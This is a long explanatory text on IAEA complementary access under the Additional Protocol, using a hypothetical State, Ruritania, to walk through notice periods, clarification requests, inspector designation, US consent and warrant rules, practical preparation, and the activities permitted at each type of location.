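Under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can also seek access to undeclared locations by requesting a special inspection. It can do this if it considers that the information available to it, including the State's explanations, is not adequate to fulfil its responsibilities. The protocol leaves this power in place. For a State without a protocol in force, a special inspection is the main way for the IAEA to reach such locations without an invitation.

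| | Access under Article 5.c | Special inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A question or inconsistency about the declaration | The IAEA considers its information inadequate |
| Scope | Sampling at the named location, then limited further checks if the question remains | Additional information and locations, without the rule that sampling comes first |
| Notice | At least 24 hours | As promptly as possible after consultations with the State |
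| Consent | The State has agreed in advance, but may offer alternatives if unable to provide access | The State's agreement, unless the Board requires it to act |
| Political cost | Lower, because the IAEA only has to raise a question | High, because the IAEA is saying that it cannot do its job |

A special inspection formally gives the IAEA broader powers. The IAEA could ask for the trading firm's records as well as entry to the warehouse. If Ruritania objected, it could take the dispute to arbitration, but the Board could call on it to act without delay even while arbitration was under way.

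The IAEA has seldom requested special inspections. According to *International Safeguards*, a set of university course notes, member States strongly discouraged them during the first two decades of the safeguards system, and the IAEA requested essentially none. It sometimes used invited visits to clarify a situation instead. A request for a special inspection is close to a public accusation, and the IAEA has to expect a dispute with the State and perhaps a divided Board.

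Article 5.c lets the IAEA ask about the warehouse without first concluding that its information about Ruritania as a whole is inadequate. Kerr and Nikitin write that the IAEA's Director General can call for a special inspection, possibly with the Board's approval, after a State has refused access. Seeking access first makes sense here too. If Ruritania offered only soil from the roadside and the question about the uranium remained, the IAEA would have a much stronger case for a special inspection than it had when the newspaper came out.

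### Are these "anytime, anywhere" inspections?

People often say the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but Goldschmidt rejects a similar belief, which he calls widespread. The belief has some basis in the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, which provides for inspectors to have access "at all times to all places and data and to any person". Goldschmidt argues that safeguards agreements cannot override the Statute, but he acknowledges that the Secretariat has not felt able to use these powers in practice. Inspectors therefore have to rely on the protocol to enter Ruritania's warehouse.

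The IAEA can request access to any location in the State, including a private house or a military base, but only to resolve a question about the State's declaration or an inconsistency in it. It must start with environmental sampling. If the State is unable to provide access, the IAEA may have to accept samples from an adjacent location.

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting the warehouse, and the visit must take place during regular working hours unless Ruritania agrees otherwise. Goldschmidt adds that the protocol sets no deadline for the State to provide access. The text fixes only the earliest time at which inspectors can arrive, although Ruritania could be expected to open the warehouse when the notice period ends, since it has a duty to provide access and knows when they want to come. For States already found in non-compliance, Goldschmidt proposed setting an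 explicit 24-hour deadline and removing the rule that sampling comes first.

Inspectors have the broadest access on a nuclear site. When they are already there, they can request access with only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, and they don't need a specific question to resolve. They have no comparable right at an undeclared warehouse elsewhere, even if they have much stronger reasons to suspect it.

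## Asking for clarification and giving notice

Under Articles 4.b to 4.e, the IAEA normally has to ask Ruritania for an explanation before it requests access to the workshop or the warehouse. Once it decides on a visit, it must give written notice, and inspectors must come during working hours. These rules give a State time to find the keys and an escort, though a dishonest State can also use that time to empty a room.

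### The State's chance to explain

If the IAEA has a question about a State's declaration or finds an inconsistency, Article 4.d requires it to give the State an opportunity to clarify the matter and help resolve it, normally before requesting access.

In the workshop's case, the IAEA would write to the State authority about the difference between the declared 200 tubes a year and the 2,000 in the catalogue. The company might reply that it could make 2,000 with a second shift, which it has never hired. If its order books and its suppliers' invoices are consistent with 200, the IAEA may accept the explanation and never ask for a visit. If the invoices show enough steel for 1,500 tubes, the IAEA has a stronger reason to visit.

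Article 4.d sets no deadline for the State's reply. It requires only that the State have an opportunity to reply, so Ruritania cannot block a visit by staying silent or repeatedly asking for another month. At some point the IAEA can say that Ruritania has had that opportunity, although the two sides could disagree about when.

The duty to answer comes from a different provision, Article 2.c, which requires a State to clarify or expand on its declaration at the IAEA's request, as far as this is relevant to safeguards. The IAEA could use one letter to make a request under Article 2.c, which Ruritania would have to answer, and to give Ruritania the opportunity required by Article 4.d.

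Inspectors don't need a question to enter the shed, so they can normally skip this step there. The procedure is less clear if the IAEA does have a question. Suppose a satellite image shows a new ventilation stack on the roof of the supposed tool store. Article 4.d covers any question or inconsistency, so Ruritania might argue that the IAEA has to ask about the stack before it requests access. The IAEA could reply that it wants to enter to assure the absence of undeclared material and activities, which it could do even if there were no stack. The IAEA has the better argument, because Ruritania's reading would make a suspicious building on a site harder to enter than an ordinary one.

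### Going in before the State has explained

The IAEA can request access before asking the State for clarification if it considers that delay "would prejudice the purpose for which the access is sought". It does not need the State's agreement to make this judgement.

The catalogue alone would hardly justify requesting access to the workshop before asking for clarification. The company published the figure itself, and its machines will probably still be there after a month of letters. The IAEA has a better case at the warehouse, where the newspaper reported thirty tonnes of uranium. If the report is true, a letter would warn whoever is hiding the uranium, and they could move it.

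Ruritania would still get a chance to explain, but after the visit. The IAEA may not draw any conclusions about the question until Ruritania has had that chance. For example, if samples from the warehouse showed traces of uranium, Ruritania might explain that the firm had once stored aircraft counterweights made of depleted uranium there. The IAEA would have to consider this explanation before concluding that the declaration was incomplete.

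The United States has told the IAEA that it foresees no circumstances in which inspectors would need access there without first giving it a chance to clarify the matter. According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, it takes this position as a nuclear-weapon State. It expects the IAEA to use visits in the United States to get better at detecting secret work in other countries, so a short delay should do little harm. A non-nuclear-weapon State could not make the same argument, because the IAEA would be looking for a secret weapons programme there.

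### What the notice contains

Under Article 4.c, the notice must be in writing and must specify the reasons for access and the activities that inspectors will carry out.

The IAEA's practical guide describes how inspectors gave notice of complementary access to the waste treatment and storage buildings at a research reactor. They had come to verify design information, and the site had never before had complementary access with two hours' notice. At the opening meeting on the second day, they gave the letter of notice, signed by a director in the IAEA's inspection department, to the State authority and the site representative at the same time. The letter gave the general purpose of the visit and said that the inspectors planned to look around, take photographs and interview staff.

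A notice for Ruritania's shed could be just as short. In a notice for the workshop, the IAEA would have to refer to the question it wants to resolve. The company would then know that the inspectors were coming to find out how many tubes it makes, though it would usually know this already from the earlier letter.

The list of activities can also help a State prepare. If the notice mentions only photographs and interviews, Ruritania has little reason to worry about traces on the floor, and it could object if the inspectors then tried to take swabs. The IAEA therefore does better to list everything its inspectors might need to do, within the limits that the protocol sets for each kind of location.

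During the negotiations, the United Kingdom warned that requiring the IAEA to state its reasons and planned activities must not let a State delay access beyond the notice period. Article 4.c does not suspend the notice period while a State disputes the reasons. A State can protest that they are too vague, but it must still give access on time.

The notice period starts when the IAEA notifies the State, even if the operator hears about the visit later. Under the European protocol that the Centre for International Law reproduces, the IAEA must also notify Euratom of visits to sites, declared nuclear material and decommissioned places, and of visits to undeclared locations where nuclear material is involved. For a workshop like Ruritania's, the IAEA would notify only the State.

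US federal law also requires the government to issue a written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge before complementary access may take place (OpenJurist, *22 USC 8122*). If Ruritania had a similar law and took six hours to issue its notice, the company would have 18 of the original 24 hours left.

### Twenty-four hours and the working day

Article 4.b.(i) requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' notice of most visits. A State may have much more warning than that, because Article 4.e restricts access to regular working hours unless the State agrees otherwise.

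Suppose the workshop is open from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, and the IAEA gives notice at 16:00 on Monday. The 24 hours end at 16:00 on Tuesday. Inspectors may enter then, but the workshop closes an hour later. Unless Ruritania lets them stay into the evening, a full visit has to start at 09:00 on Wednesday, 41 hours after the notice.

| Notice given | Notice period ends | Full visit can start | Hours after notice |
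|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | 24 |
| Monday 16:00 | Tuesday 16:00 | Wednesday 09:00 | 41 |
| Friday 16:00 | Saturday 16:00 | Monday 09:00 | 65 |
| Monday 10:00, two-hour notice on a site | Monday 12:00 | Monday 12:00, with five hours left | 2 |

In the hour available on Tuesday, IAEA inspectors could walk through the workshop, photograph the machines and count the finished tubes, then come back on Wednesday morning to go through the records. The photographs would make it harder for the company to remove something overnight without being noticed.

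The protocol does not define regular working hours. The operator of a factory that runs all night could hardly claim that it is closed at 20:00, but the State might argue that the phrase refers to office hours.

Article 4.e limits when inspectors can enter, but not when the IAEA can give notice. On the wording alone, the IAEA could notify Ruritania at 09:00 on Sunday and enter the workshop at 09:00 on Monday. But this would work badly if nobody was there on Sunday to act on the notice.

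The practical guide describes a similar problem at a shut-down nuclear power plant. The IAEA gave 24 hours' notice towards the end of a working day, when all the staff had gone home. The State authority had to arrange transport, inform the operator's office in the capital and go to the plant to help the inspectors. Afterwards, the authority and the IAEA agreed that the IAEA would give notice for such places early in the day.

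Giving notice at 09:00 also suits the IAEA, because staff learn of the visit while they are at work and inspectors can start a full day 24 hours later. Notice at 16:00 is worse because staff may not see it until the next morning, and if inspectors delay their visit to get a full day, a dishonest operator has an extra 17 hours.

The minimum notice is 24 hours, but the IAEA sometimes gives more. For a uranium mine in one State, the notice is typically longer because the visitors have to charter a flight, find a four-wheel-drive vehicle for the unpaved roads and book rooms in the nearest town, more than 100 kilometres away. The roads are dangerous in winter, and drivers risk hitting wild animals during the rest of the year. The IAEA and the State authority now charter flights between the town and the mine so they can complete the visit in a day.

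The longer notice probably makes IAEA visits to mines only slightly less effective. Nobody can hide a pit or a processing plant in three days, although someone could remove drums of uranium concentrate or alter the production records.

The IAEA must give 24 hours' notice of a visit away from a site, even in urgent cases. If it learned at noon that workers were loading drums onto lorries at the warehouse, it could skip the request for clarification, but inspectors could not go in before noon the next day unless Ruritania let them.

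### Two hours on a site

The two-hour minimum notice for places on a site applies only if the IAEA asks for it and the access is in conjunction with an ad hoc or routine inspection, or a visit to verify design information, on that site. Inspectors who have come solely for complementary access cannot use the shorter period. If they also wanted to enter a building their notice did not cover, they would need to give a new notice of 24 hours.

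Inspectors counting fuel at Ruritania's reactor give notice at 10:00 that they want to visit a shed on the site. They can enter at 12:00 and look around until the site closes at 17:00. If they had waited until 15:30 to give notice, the two hours would have ended at 17:30, and Ruritania could have kept the shed locked until 09:00 the next day, 17 and a half hours after the notice.

Article 4 does not require inspectors to leave the site during the two hours, which the Netherlands had wanted to avoid. They can keep counting fuel, and might notice someone loading a van outside the shed.

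However, Ruritania often knows days ahead that inspectors will be on the site and may ask, with two hours' notice, to see any building. A comparison by Rosenthal and colleagues shows that, under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA gives at least a week's notice of design information verification and of most routine inspections at reactors. At 10:00 Ruritania learns only which building the inspectors have chosen. To be safe, a State hiding something in the shed would have to remove it before every announced inspection.

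Neither the protocol nor the negotiating record explains how complementary access would work during an unannounced routine inspection, but Rosenthal and colleagues think one could assume that the two-hour rule applies. The inspectors would then arrive without warning but give Ruritania two hours' notice that they wanted to see the shed.

A request for clarification can also alert an operator to a possible visit, since the IAEA tells operators that they may anticipate a two-hour notice if they have recently received such a request.

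### Exceptional circumstances

On a site, notice can be shorter than two hours in "exceptional circumstances", which the protocol does not define. The practical guide gives the example of a shipment that is about to leave, which inspectors could miss if they had to wait two hours.

Japan accepted the phrase on the understanding that it meant something like "hot pursuit" or the "clear and present danger" that had existed in Iraq. South Korea wanted a very strict interpretation. The Secretariat said it could accept Japan's understanding but found "hot pursuit" too dramatic. It also wanted the phrase to cover a more ordinary case, in which an inspector on a site sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation and access.

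A puzzling pipe running from the reactor hall to the shed would meet the Secretariat's standard but probably not South Korea's. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the text and the record are clear that the IAEA alone decides when circumstances are exceptional. Ruritania could complain afterwards that the pipe was not exceptional, but it could not insist on the full two hours' notice.

Inspectors probably have to give some notice even in exceptional circumstances. An earlier draft would have allowed them to give none in such cases, and Japan proposed "less than two hours" instead. The notice must be in writing, so even an inspector who sees a lorry backing up to a shed must hand over a letter before going in.

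### How Committee 24 chose the periods

In its first drafts, the Secretariat proposed 24 hours' notice for most visits, and none if inspectors were already on a site for another purpose. In response, Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany proposed in writing at least 24 hours everywhere. At the meetings in October 1996, Algeria asked for 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria asked for 48. Syria and Saudi Arabia later suggested 48 or even 72 hours.

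Many of these proposals had practical reasons. Some buildings on a site contain no nuclear material and stay locked, and the inspectors' escorts might not be able to get in. Argentina pointed out that arranging access to private property could take more than 24 hours. Syria and Saudi Arabia said that countries had different administrative procedures for admitting inspectors and their equipment.

The Secretariat thought the notice period should depend on what the inspectors wanted to see. If an inspector in a control room asked what was behind a door, the State could not reasonably require 24 hours' notice. But if the inspector wanted to enter a neighbouring building that people did not use every day, the State might reasonably ask for some notice.

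New Zealand, the United States, Finland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria opposed requiring 24 hours' notice when inspectors were already on a site. The Secretariat then explained that "no notice" had meant short notice, and that two hours at most had been enough in field trials. In January 1997, Germany offered a compromise that kept 24 hours as the general rule but let the IAEA shorten the notice on a site to two hours or even less. Most of the States that spoke supported some version of it. The United States argued that two hours' notice was not new, because the IAEA already gave that much for its "unannounced" inspections.

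The Secretariat also reported that in 34 of 35 cases during the trials, inspectors got into places on a site within 15 minutes of asking. This is good evidence that two hours' notice is enough for a State that wants to cooperate, but much weaker evidence for one that doesn't, because States that agree to a trial have good reason to give access quickly.

Brazil still worried that 24 hours' notice was too short, and Chile had the same concern about locations outside the government's direct control. The Secretariat promised to apply the rules flexibly but insisted that the IAEA needed the authority to act promptly. When Syria and Saudi Arabia asked for longer notice, the chairman refused to reopen the question, because the comprehensive safeguards agreement already contained notice periods for inspections.

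The notice periods are therefore based mostly on how long it takes to arrange a visit and on what States had already accepted. Australia and Japan warned that notice could defeat the purpose of access, which led to the exception on sites. But in the debate that Rosenthal and colleagues describe, nobody estimated how long it would take to clear out or clean a building.

### What a State could hide in the time

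In the two hours between the notice and the visit to the shed, staff could mop the floor and remove papers, computers, small containers or anything else that fits in a van. They would not have time to dismantle a large machine, take out the ventilation ducts or demolish a shielded room. Hurried cleaning would probably leave traces of any nuclear material they had handled, since some traces can survive even careful cleaning. Inspectors would already be on the site, and if they saw staff doing any of this, the IAEA would have good grounds to shorten the notice.

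The 41 hours at the workshop include two nights. If the company had 1,800 excess tubes, it could move them out on the first night. Removing the machines that made them would be much harder, especially if the workshop had to look like a normal business on Wednesday morning. The company could rewrite its own sales records, but it could not change the invoices in its suppliers' files. Inspectors might therefore find the right number of tubes and still see that the workshop had far too many machines for its declared output.

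At the warehouse, two or three lorries could take away thirty tonnes of uranium in an afternoon, so it would make little difference whether Ruritania had 24 hours' warning or 41. The inspectors' best hope of finding traces would be that a drum had leaked, or that dust from the outside of the drums had settled on the floor.

The extra 17 hours would matter more if someone had secretly resumed work in the decommissioned university laboratory. A small crew might need a full day to unbolt the equipment, load it and scrub the benches, and could use the second night to repaint the walls. The inspectors would then find an empty room, as Ruritania had declared, but they might ask why a laboratory supposedly out of use for years had fresh paint.

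Short notice is therefore most useful for detecting large or fixed equipment and work that leaves nuclear traces. It is least useful for detecting documents, computer files and small parts that have never touched nuclear material, because someone can remove them in minutes.

The request for clarification may give the State far more warning of a visit to the workshop or the warehouse than the notice does. Suppose the IAEA writes to Ruritania on 1 March, receives an unconvincing answer on 22 March and gives notice the next day. By the time inspectors arrive on 24 March, Ruritania has known about the question for 23 days. Cutting the notice from 24 hours to two would shorten that by less than a day. If the IAEA uses the exception in Article 4.d and asks for the explanation after the visit, Ruritania could have only a day's warning.

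## Preparing for the visit and getting inspectors in

Once the IAEA gives notice of a visit to the rotor workshop, Ruritania may have only 24 hours to get inspectors into a private company's premises. It can do this only if it has done most of the preparation long before. It must already have accepted the inspectors and issued their visas. Someone must be on duty to read the notice, and its officials need the legal power to act if the owner refuses.

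### Accepting the inspectors by name

An IAEA inspector can work in a State only after the State has accepted that person, a procedure called designation. Under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA must get the State's consent to each designation. Article 11 of the Additional Protocol speeds this up. Once the Director General informs the State that the Board of Governors has approved someone as a safeguards inspector, the State has three months to reject that person. If it does not reply in that time, the designation takes effect.

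According to the IAEA, most States reply only when they object. The *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* notes that the United States voluntarily followed procedures like those in Article 11 for several years before its own protocol required them.

The model safeguards agreement does not require a State to give grounds for objecting to an inspector, and a State can object even to one it accepted years ago. The IAEA then has to propose someone else. A single objection has very little consequence for the State, but the Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board if they would impede inspections.

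A State could misuse this right. Ruritania could withdraw its acceptance of the one inspector on the team who knows centrifuges well on the day it receives notice of the visit to the workshop. The IAEA is better protected if it has many other inspectors designated for Ruritania, and it encourages States to accept everyone it proposes.

Some objections to inspectors are predictable. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* section prohibits inspections in the United States by nationals of any country that the Secretary of State has designated as a supporter of international terrorism. The IAEA can plan around such a rule more easily than around an objection raised on the day of the visit.

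### Visas and equipment

Under Article 12, a State must issue a visa to a designated inspector within one month of a request. The visa must allow multiple entries and be valid for at least a year, and the State must renew it for as long as the inspector is designated. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2020) lists these visas among States' general duties under the protocol.

If inspectors had to apply for a visa before each trip, Ruritania would learn of a visit from the application, weeks before it received the notice. Inspectors with a valid visa can travel the same evening. This works only for inspectors already on the list. If the Director General told Ruritania about a new inspector on 1 March, and Ruritania used all the time it was allowed, that inspector might not have a visa until 1 July.

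The inspectors' equipment also has to cross the border. States that have joined the agreement on the IAEA's privileges and immunities may not charge duty on it, but a customs officer unfamiliar with the IAEA may still hold a radiation detector for days. The IAEA describes one State where customs, the foreign ministry, the atomic energy authority and universities have a binding protocol on such matters. The customs office at the airport keeps a copy, and the State authority sends it an updated list of designated inspectors.

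### From the notice to the gate

The IAEA normally sends its notice by fax or email and may phone to check that it has arrived. In one State with a large nuclear fuel cycle, a communication centre receives the notice. It operates around the clock, although visits take place in working hours. The centre confirms receipt to the IAEA and phones the responsible staff at the State authority. Each call connects automatically to a conference line, where a communications officer goes through the notice with them.

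The staff then call the operator. The authority in this State requires a contact person and a backup for every site and every other declared location, so the staff already know whom to call. The authority sends the contact a copy of the notice with the inspectors' names, and a letter that confirms the basic details and names the officials who will attend.

On the phone, the authority reviews the declaration and the expected activities with the operator. It also asks practical questions, including:

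- Which staff have to be there to open all the relevant areas?
- What are the business hours that day, and is anything major happening on the site?
- What safety rules apply to visitors, and can the inspectors complete any training online before they arrive?
- Is there enough safety equipment for everyone?
- Which offices can the inspectors and the officials use?
- Will the operator need managed access?

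The question about major events could be very important at the rotor workshop. If the company had long planned to replace two machines that day, Ruritania should tell the IAEA before the inspectors see the machines on a lorry.

The operator must also find maps of the site and its buildings, and the documents that support the declaration. An old map can cause confusion. At a nuclear centre in another State, inspectors walked around with the declaration and a satellite image, and some things in the image did not match the site. One was a shed that the centre had since demolished, and another was the shadow of a tree. The inspectors and the site representative settled these points on the spot and agreed on improvements to the declaration.

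Before the inspectors arrive, the authority meets the operator at the location, preferably one and a half to two hours before the visit starts. They go over everyone's role and may walk the route to look for hazards, such as construction work, and find a way around them. They also settle what managed access the operator wants to request.

When the inspectors reach the gate, officials and facility staff check their credentials against the names in the notice. Staff then process the inspectors and their equipment for entry, and all three parties hold an opening briefing on safety, procedure and the timetable. The operator may give a short presentation about the facility, though the IAEA advises leaving out marketing. Staff hand over marked and numbered copies of the documents and take the inspectors to the area named in the notice.

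Getting inspectors through the gate can also take time. One facility asks the IAEA in advance for each inspector's name, travel document number, laptop number, medical certificate and training record, as well as shoe and head sizes so that it can have boots and a helmet ready. A rotor workshop that has never had an inspector probably has no form for requesting these details, but the State authority could send it one with the notice.

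Two hours' notice on a site leaves no time for most of this preparation. According to another State's procedure, if no official is already there for the inspection, the authority is unlikely to attend and may learn of the visit only afterwards. The staff at Ruritania's reactor therefore need to know how to receive a notice for the shed and open the building without help from the capital.

### The right to accompany inspectors

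Article 4.f lets Ruritania send representatives with the inspectors, as long as this does not delay the inspectors or otherwise impede their work. The comprehensive safeguards agreement has the same rule for inspections.

Officials can help both sides by translating, explaining to a nervous manager why an inspector is photographing a machine, and checking that the inspectors keep to the activities in the notice. They also give Ruritania its own account of what happened, in case it later disagrees with the IAEA.

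If the official is late, though, Ruritania cannot use Article 4.f to keep the inspectors waiting. The operator's staff can start the visit. In the State with the second procedure, the authority decides whether to attend each visit made with 24 hours' notice. If it does not attend, it holds a teleconference with the operator and the inspectors at the start so that everyone understands the visit's purpose.

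Many operators also require their own escort for security or radiation protection. The protocol does not give operators a separate right to delay inspectors, so a plant that limits each escort to two visitors needs a second escort for a team of three.

The United States requires its personnel to accompany inspectors at all times, and *Complementary Access* (2008), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids any visit without a government host team. If a snowstorm delayed that team, the inspectors would have to wait outside under the American rule, although the protocol gives the United States no right to make them wait for an escort. The government can reduce this risk by sending officials from a nearby office, but the two rules would still conflict.

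### What a private owner has to accept

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between Ruritania and the IAEA, so it does not by itself bind the rotor company. Ruritania needs a domestic law that requires the company to give inspectors access, or at least gives officials the power to enter with them.

Ruritania has different means of making the owners of its four places admit inspectors. It can make access a condition of the reactor institute's licence. The workshop already sends it information for the declaration, so a law that requires those reports can also require access. The university may have given up its licence along with its uranium, and if it has let the old laboratory to an electronics firm, the firm's staff may never have seen a radiation detector. The trading firm has no reason to expect a visit from the State authority, and a power that covers only licence holders would not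 get inspectors into its warehouse.

The IAEA advises authorities to explain the visits in advance to commercial owners without government funding, who may worry about their secrets. In exceptional cases, an authority may need help from the local police. The police need a legal basis too, so the authority should check its powers before it has a visit to arrange.

The United States wrote its rules before its protocol took effect in January 2009. It signed the protocol in 1998, passed the implementing law in December 2006 and published detailed regulations for commercial locations in October 2008.

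### Consent and warrants in the United States

Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the government must authorise every visit and give the owner a separate written notice for each one. The notice must state the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose the location, what the inspectors will do, when they will start, how long they expect to stay, and their names and titles. If officials can't deliver the notice, they can post it prominently at the location, though posting it doesn't get inspectors through a locked door.

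For most commercial locations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends the notice and asks for consent. The owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner has not consented within four hours, the bureau seeks an administrative search warrant, a court order that allows officials to enter for an inspection.

The bureau can have little time to get a warrant. If the IAEA gives notice at 09:00 on Monday and the bureau notifies the company at 11:00, the company has until 15:00 to consent. If it does not, the bureau has 18 hours to get a warrant for a visit at 09:00 on Tuesday, and most courts are closed for most of that time.

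A federal district or magistrate judge hears the request for a warrant without the owner present, unless the government asks for a different procedure. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government's affidavit (a sworn statement) meets the legal requirements. The affidavit must state that the protocol is in force and applies to the location, and that the visit complies with Article 4. It must also list the areas, items and documents to be searched or seized and give the expected times.

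The government may find it harder to explain why the IAEA chose the location. The U.S. Code allows two grounds for the choice. The first is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that the reported information about the location is wrong or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of this. The second is a reasonable general administrative plan based on specific neutral criteria.

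Neither ground fits the protocol perfectly. A question about an American workshop might justify a visit under Article 4.a.(ii) without amounting to probable cause. The government would then need to show that the choice of workshop followed a plan, although the IAEA may have chosen it because it looked odd. Neutral criteria fit better when a visit needs no question, but the IAEA may say in its notice only that it wants to assure the absence of undeclared material. An official would have little to put in the affidavit unless the IAEA explained its choice more fully.

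A warrant can also be less flexible than consent. It must identify the IAEA's team and the American representatives, so the government might have to go back to the judge if an inspector changes late. An owner who consents agrees to everything the regulations allow for that kind of location, with exceptions for some defence technology and national security matters.

When the notice is two hours or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent allowed by the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Congress evidently saw that nobody could count on getting a warrant in two hours. Because of the constitutional limit, an owner can still argue in court that a particular entry was unlawful.

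Anyone who wilfully refuses, disrupts or delays an authorised visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, and each day the violation continues counts as a separate one. Since the same law allows owners to withhold consent, the penalty presumably applies only once a judge has issued a warrant, or when the law requires none. The fine might not deter a company hiding 1,800 rotor tubes. A warrant is the stronger tool because it lets officials enter the site.

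The government also tries to make it easier for owners to consent. On request, the bureau sends an advance team to help the location prepare, free of charge, although it may not have a team available for a visit at 24 hours' notice. Employees of the federal environmental, workplace safety and mine safety agencies may not take part in visits to private premises, so owners need not fear that a safety regulator will accompany the IAEA and cite them for violations.

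The owner's opening briefing may last no more than an hour. That is reasonable on a full day, but it could take up the inspectors' whole first visit if they arrived an hour before closing time. American rules reduce this problem by directing the host team to aim for ordinary business hours but not to stop a visit that runs outside them.

### What a State without nuclear weapons can copy

Ruritania could copy the written notice, the four-hour limit and the warrant, but its obligations differ from those of a nuclear-weapon State. The American regulations provide for visits to undeclared locations only where the US government agrees, whereas Ruritania agreed in advance when it accepted Article 5.c.

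The Code of Federal Regulations also prevents the bureau from seeking access for environmental sampling at a named location until the President has told Congress that he will permit it. In Ruritania, the same rule would keep inspectors from wiping the warehouse floor to collect samples until the government allowed it.

A refused warrant would be most serious for a privately owned building on the reactor site. The protocol allows no alternative to access there, so Ruritania would break its obligation even if its officials had done everything they could. At the workshop, Ruritania could try to answer the IAEA's question by other means.

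Ruritania should let a judge approve entry once officials show that the protocol covers the place and that the IAEA has stated a permitted purpose. If the judge also required evidence of wrongdoing, inspectors might never get into an ordinary shed that nobody suspects. If Ruritania's constitution requires more than this, the American idea of neutral criteria could help. The authority might also ask the workshop for written consent each year when it collects the declaration, but the company could withdraw that consent, so the authority would still need to be able to get a warrant.

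### Why willing hosts still keep inspectors waiting

Many delays have nothing to do with the law. The IAEA's practical guide mentions most of the problems in this table, and a State can easily prevent nearly all of them.

| Problem | What happens at the gate | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing key | Staff seldom use the building and cannot open it | Give the security department keys to every building and test them |
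| Tenant or contractor controls the building | The people inside have never heard of the IAEA | Agree on access in advance and brief them on what inspectors do |
| Manager is away | Nobody present feels able to authorise entry | Name a deputy who can decide alone |
| Unsuitable or untrained escort | The escort does not share a language with the inspectors, or stops them taking photographs that the notice allows | Train several escorts and arrange alternates |
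| Expired safety training | An inspector cannot enter an area that requires a respirator | Track expiry dates and offer training online |
| Equipment held at customs | The team arrives without its instruments | Give border officials a contact at the State authority |

The IAEA suggests that facilities ask for the inspectors' gender in advance and assign escorts of the same gender where they can. At several facilities, only women know the entry code for the women's bathroom, so a man escorting a female inspector has to find a female colleague.

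Getting a key can also be a problem. The reactor institute may have let the shed to a maintenance contractor who changed the lock, and might discover this only when the inspectors are standing outside. Ruritania has to provide access whatever the lease says, so the institute should have reserved a right of entry when it let the building.

### Mock visits

Several States have practised with mock visits, which they and the IAEA have found useful. A mock visit can test whether the notice reaches the right people, whether they act on it, and whether staff can open every building on a site, including those that other companies control. Some States hold a tabletop exercise, and some follow it with a limited exercise at the location itself.

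A tabletop discussion can show that two offices each expected the other to call the operator, but finding out that the key to the shed no longer fits takes a practice drill. Ruritania's authority would pick a building without telling the institute which one, send a practice notice and time how long it takes to get the door open. It could also call the backup contact when the usual one is on holiday.

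An exercise held with little warning is a better test, because staff who know the date will have charged their phones and found the keys. Even then, it tests only people who want to let the inspectors in. The exercise could also teach a dishonest operator how quickly it can clear a room, although the operator could rehearse that without the authority's help.

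## What inspectors may do at the location

The activities inspectors may carry out depend on the type of location. Article 6 of the Additional Protocol has four lists of activities, one for each group of locations in Article 5. The table follows the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

| Activity | Sites and decommissioned places (6.a) | Mines and declared material (6.b) | Other declared locations (6.c) | Undeclared locations (6.d) |
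|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before anything else |
| Visual observation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the samples leave the question open |
| Radiation detection and measurement devices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the samples leave the question open |
| Counting items of nuclear material | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Non-destructive measurements and sampling | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
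| Examining records | Not listed | Records on the quantities, origin and disposition of the material | Safeguards-relevant production and shipping records | Not listed |
| Seals and other tamper-indicating devices | Those in the Subsidiary Arrangements | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Other objective measures | If the Board has agreed to their use, and after consulting the State | Same | Same | If the State agrees, and only after sampling |

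The first list applies to Ruritania's shed and its old laboratory, the second to places like the shielding company with 21,500 kilograms of depleted uranium, the third to the rotor workshop, and the last to the warehouse.

Article 6's lists of permitted activities are narrower than the list for ordinary inspections. Under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors can also check the operator's measuring instruments and use surveillance, such as cameras that keep recording after the inspectors leave. Article 6 does not expressly allow them to leave a camera at the location.

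The list for sites also omits counting and sampling nuclear material, presumably because a building like the shed should contain none. If inspectors found a drum of uranium there, they could still identify it with a radiation detector. The comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material, so Ruritania would have to report the drum, and inspectors could measure its contents under that agreement.

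### Records at an undeclared location

In the IAEA practical guide's summary of these activities, the entry for undeclared locations includes examining production and shipping records if the samples have not resolved the question. Article 6.d does not give inspectors that right. The line may have been copied by mistake from the guide's entry for places like the workshop, where it is correct.

The treaty prevails over the guide because the guide has no legal status. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the treaty's text and negotiating record that, at an undeclared location, the IAEA needs the State's agreement to use any technique beyond sampling, visual observation and radiation devices. Ruritania could therefore refuse to show inspectors the trading firm's delivery notes without breaching Article 6, though it would have little reason to refuse if the notes proved that no uranium had ever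 arrived.

The guide also omits a limit that applies at the workshop, where the treaty allows inspectors to examine only "safeguards relevant" production and shipping records. If the company makes hydraulic cylinders as well as rotor tubes, it can object to handing over the customer list for the cylinders. The objection would fail if both products were made on the same machines, because inspectors could then use the hours spent on cylinders to help work out how many tubes the company could have made.

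### Looking around

Visual observation means walking through a place and comparing it with what the State has declared. In a store for tools and spare parts, inspectors would expect shelves, a workbench and perhaps a forklift. They would ask about thick concrete walls, filtered ventilation or a power supply large enough for a factory. In a workshop, they can estimate the maximum output from the number and type of machines. But they cannot see what is in a closed drum or what an empty room was used for last year.

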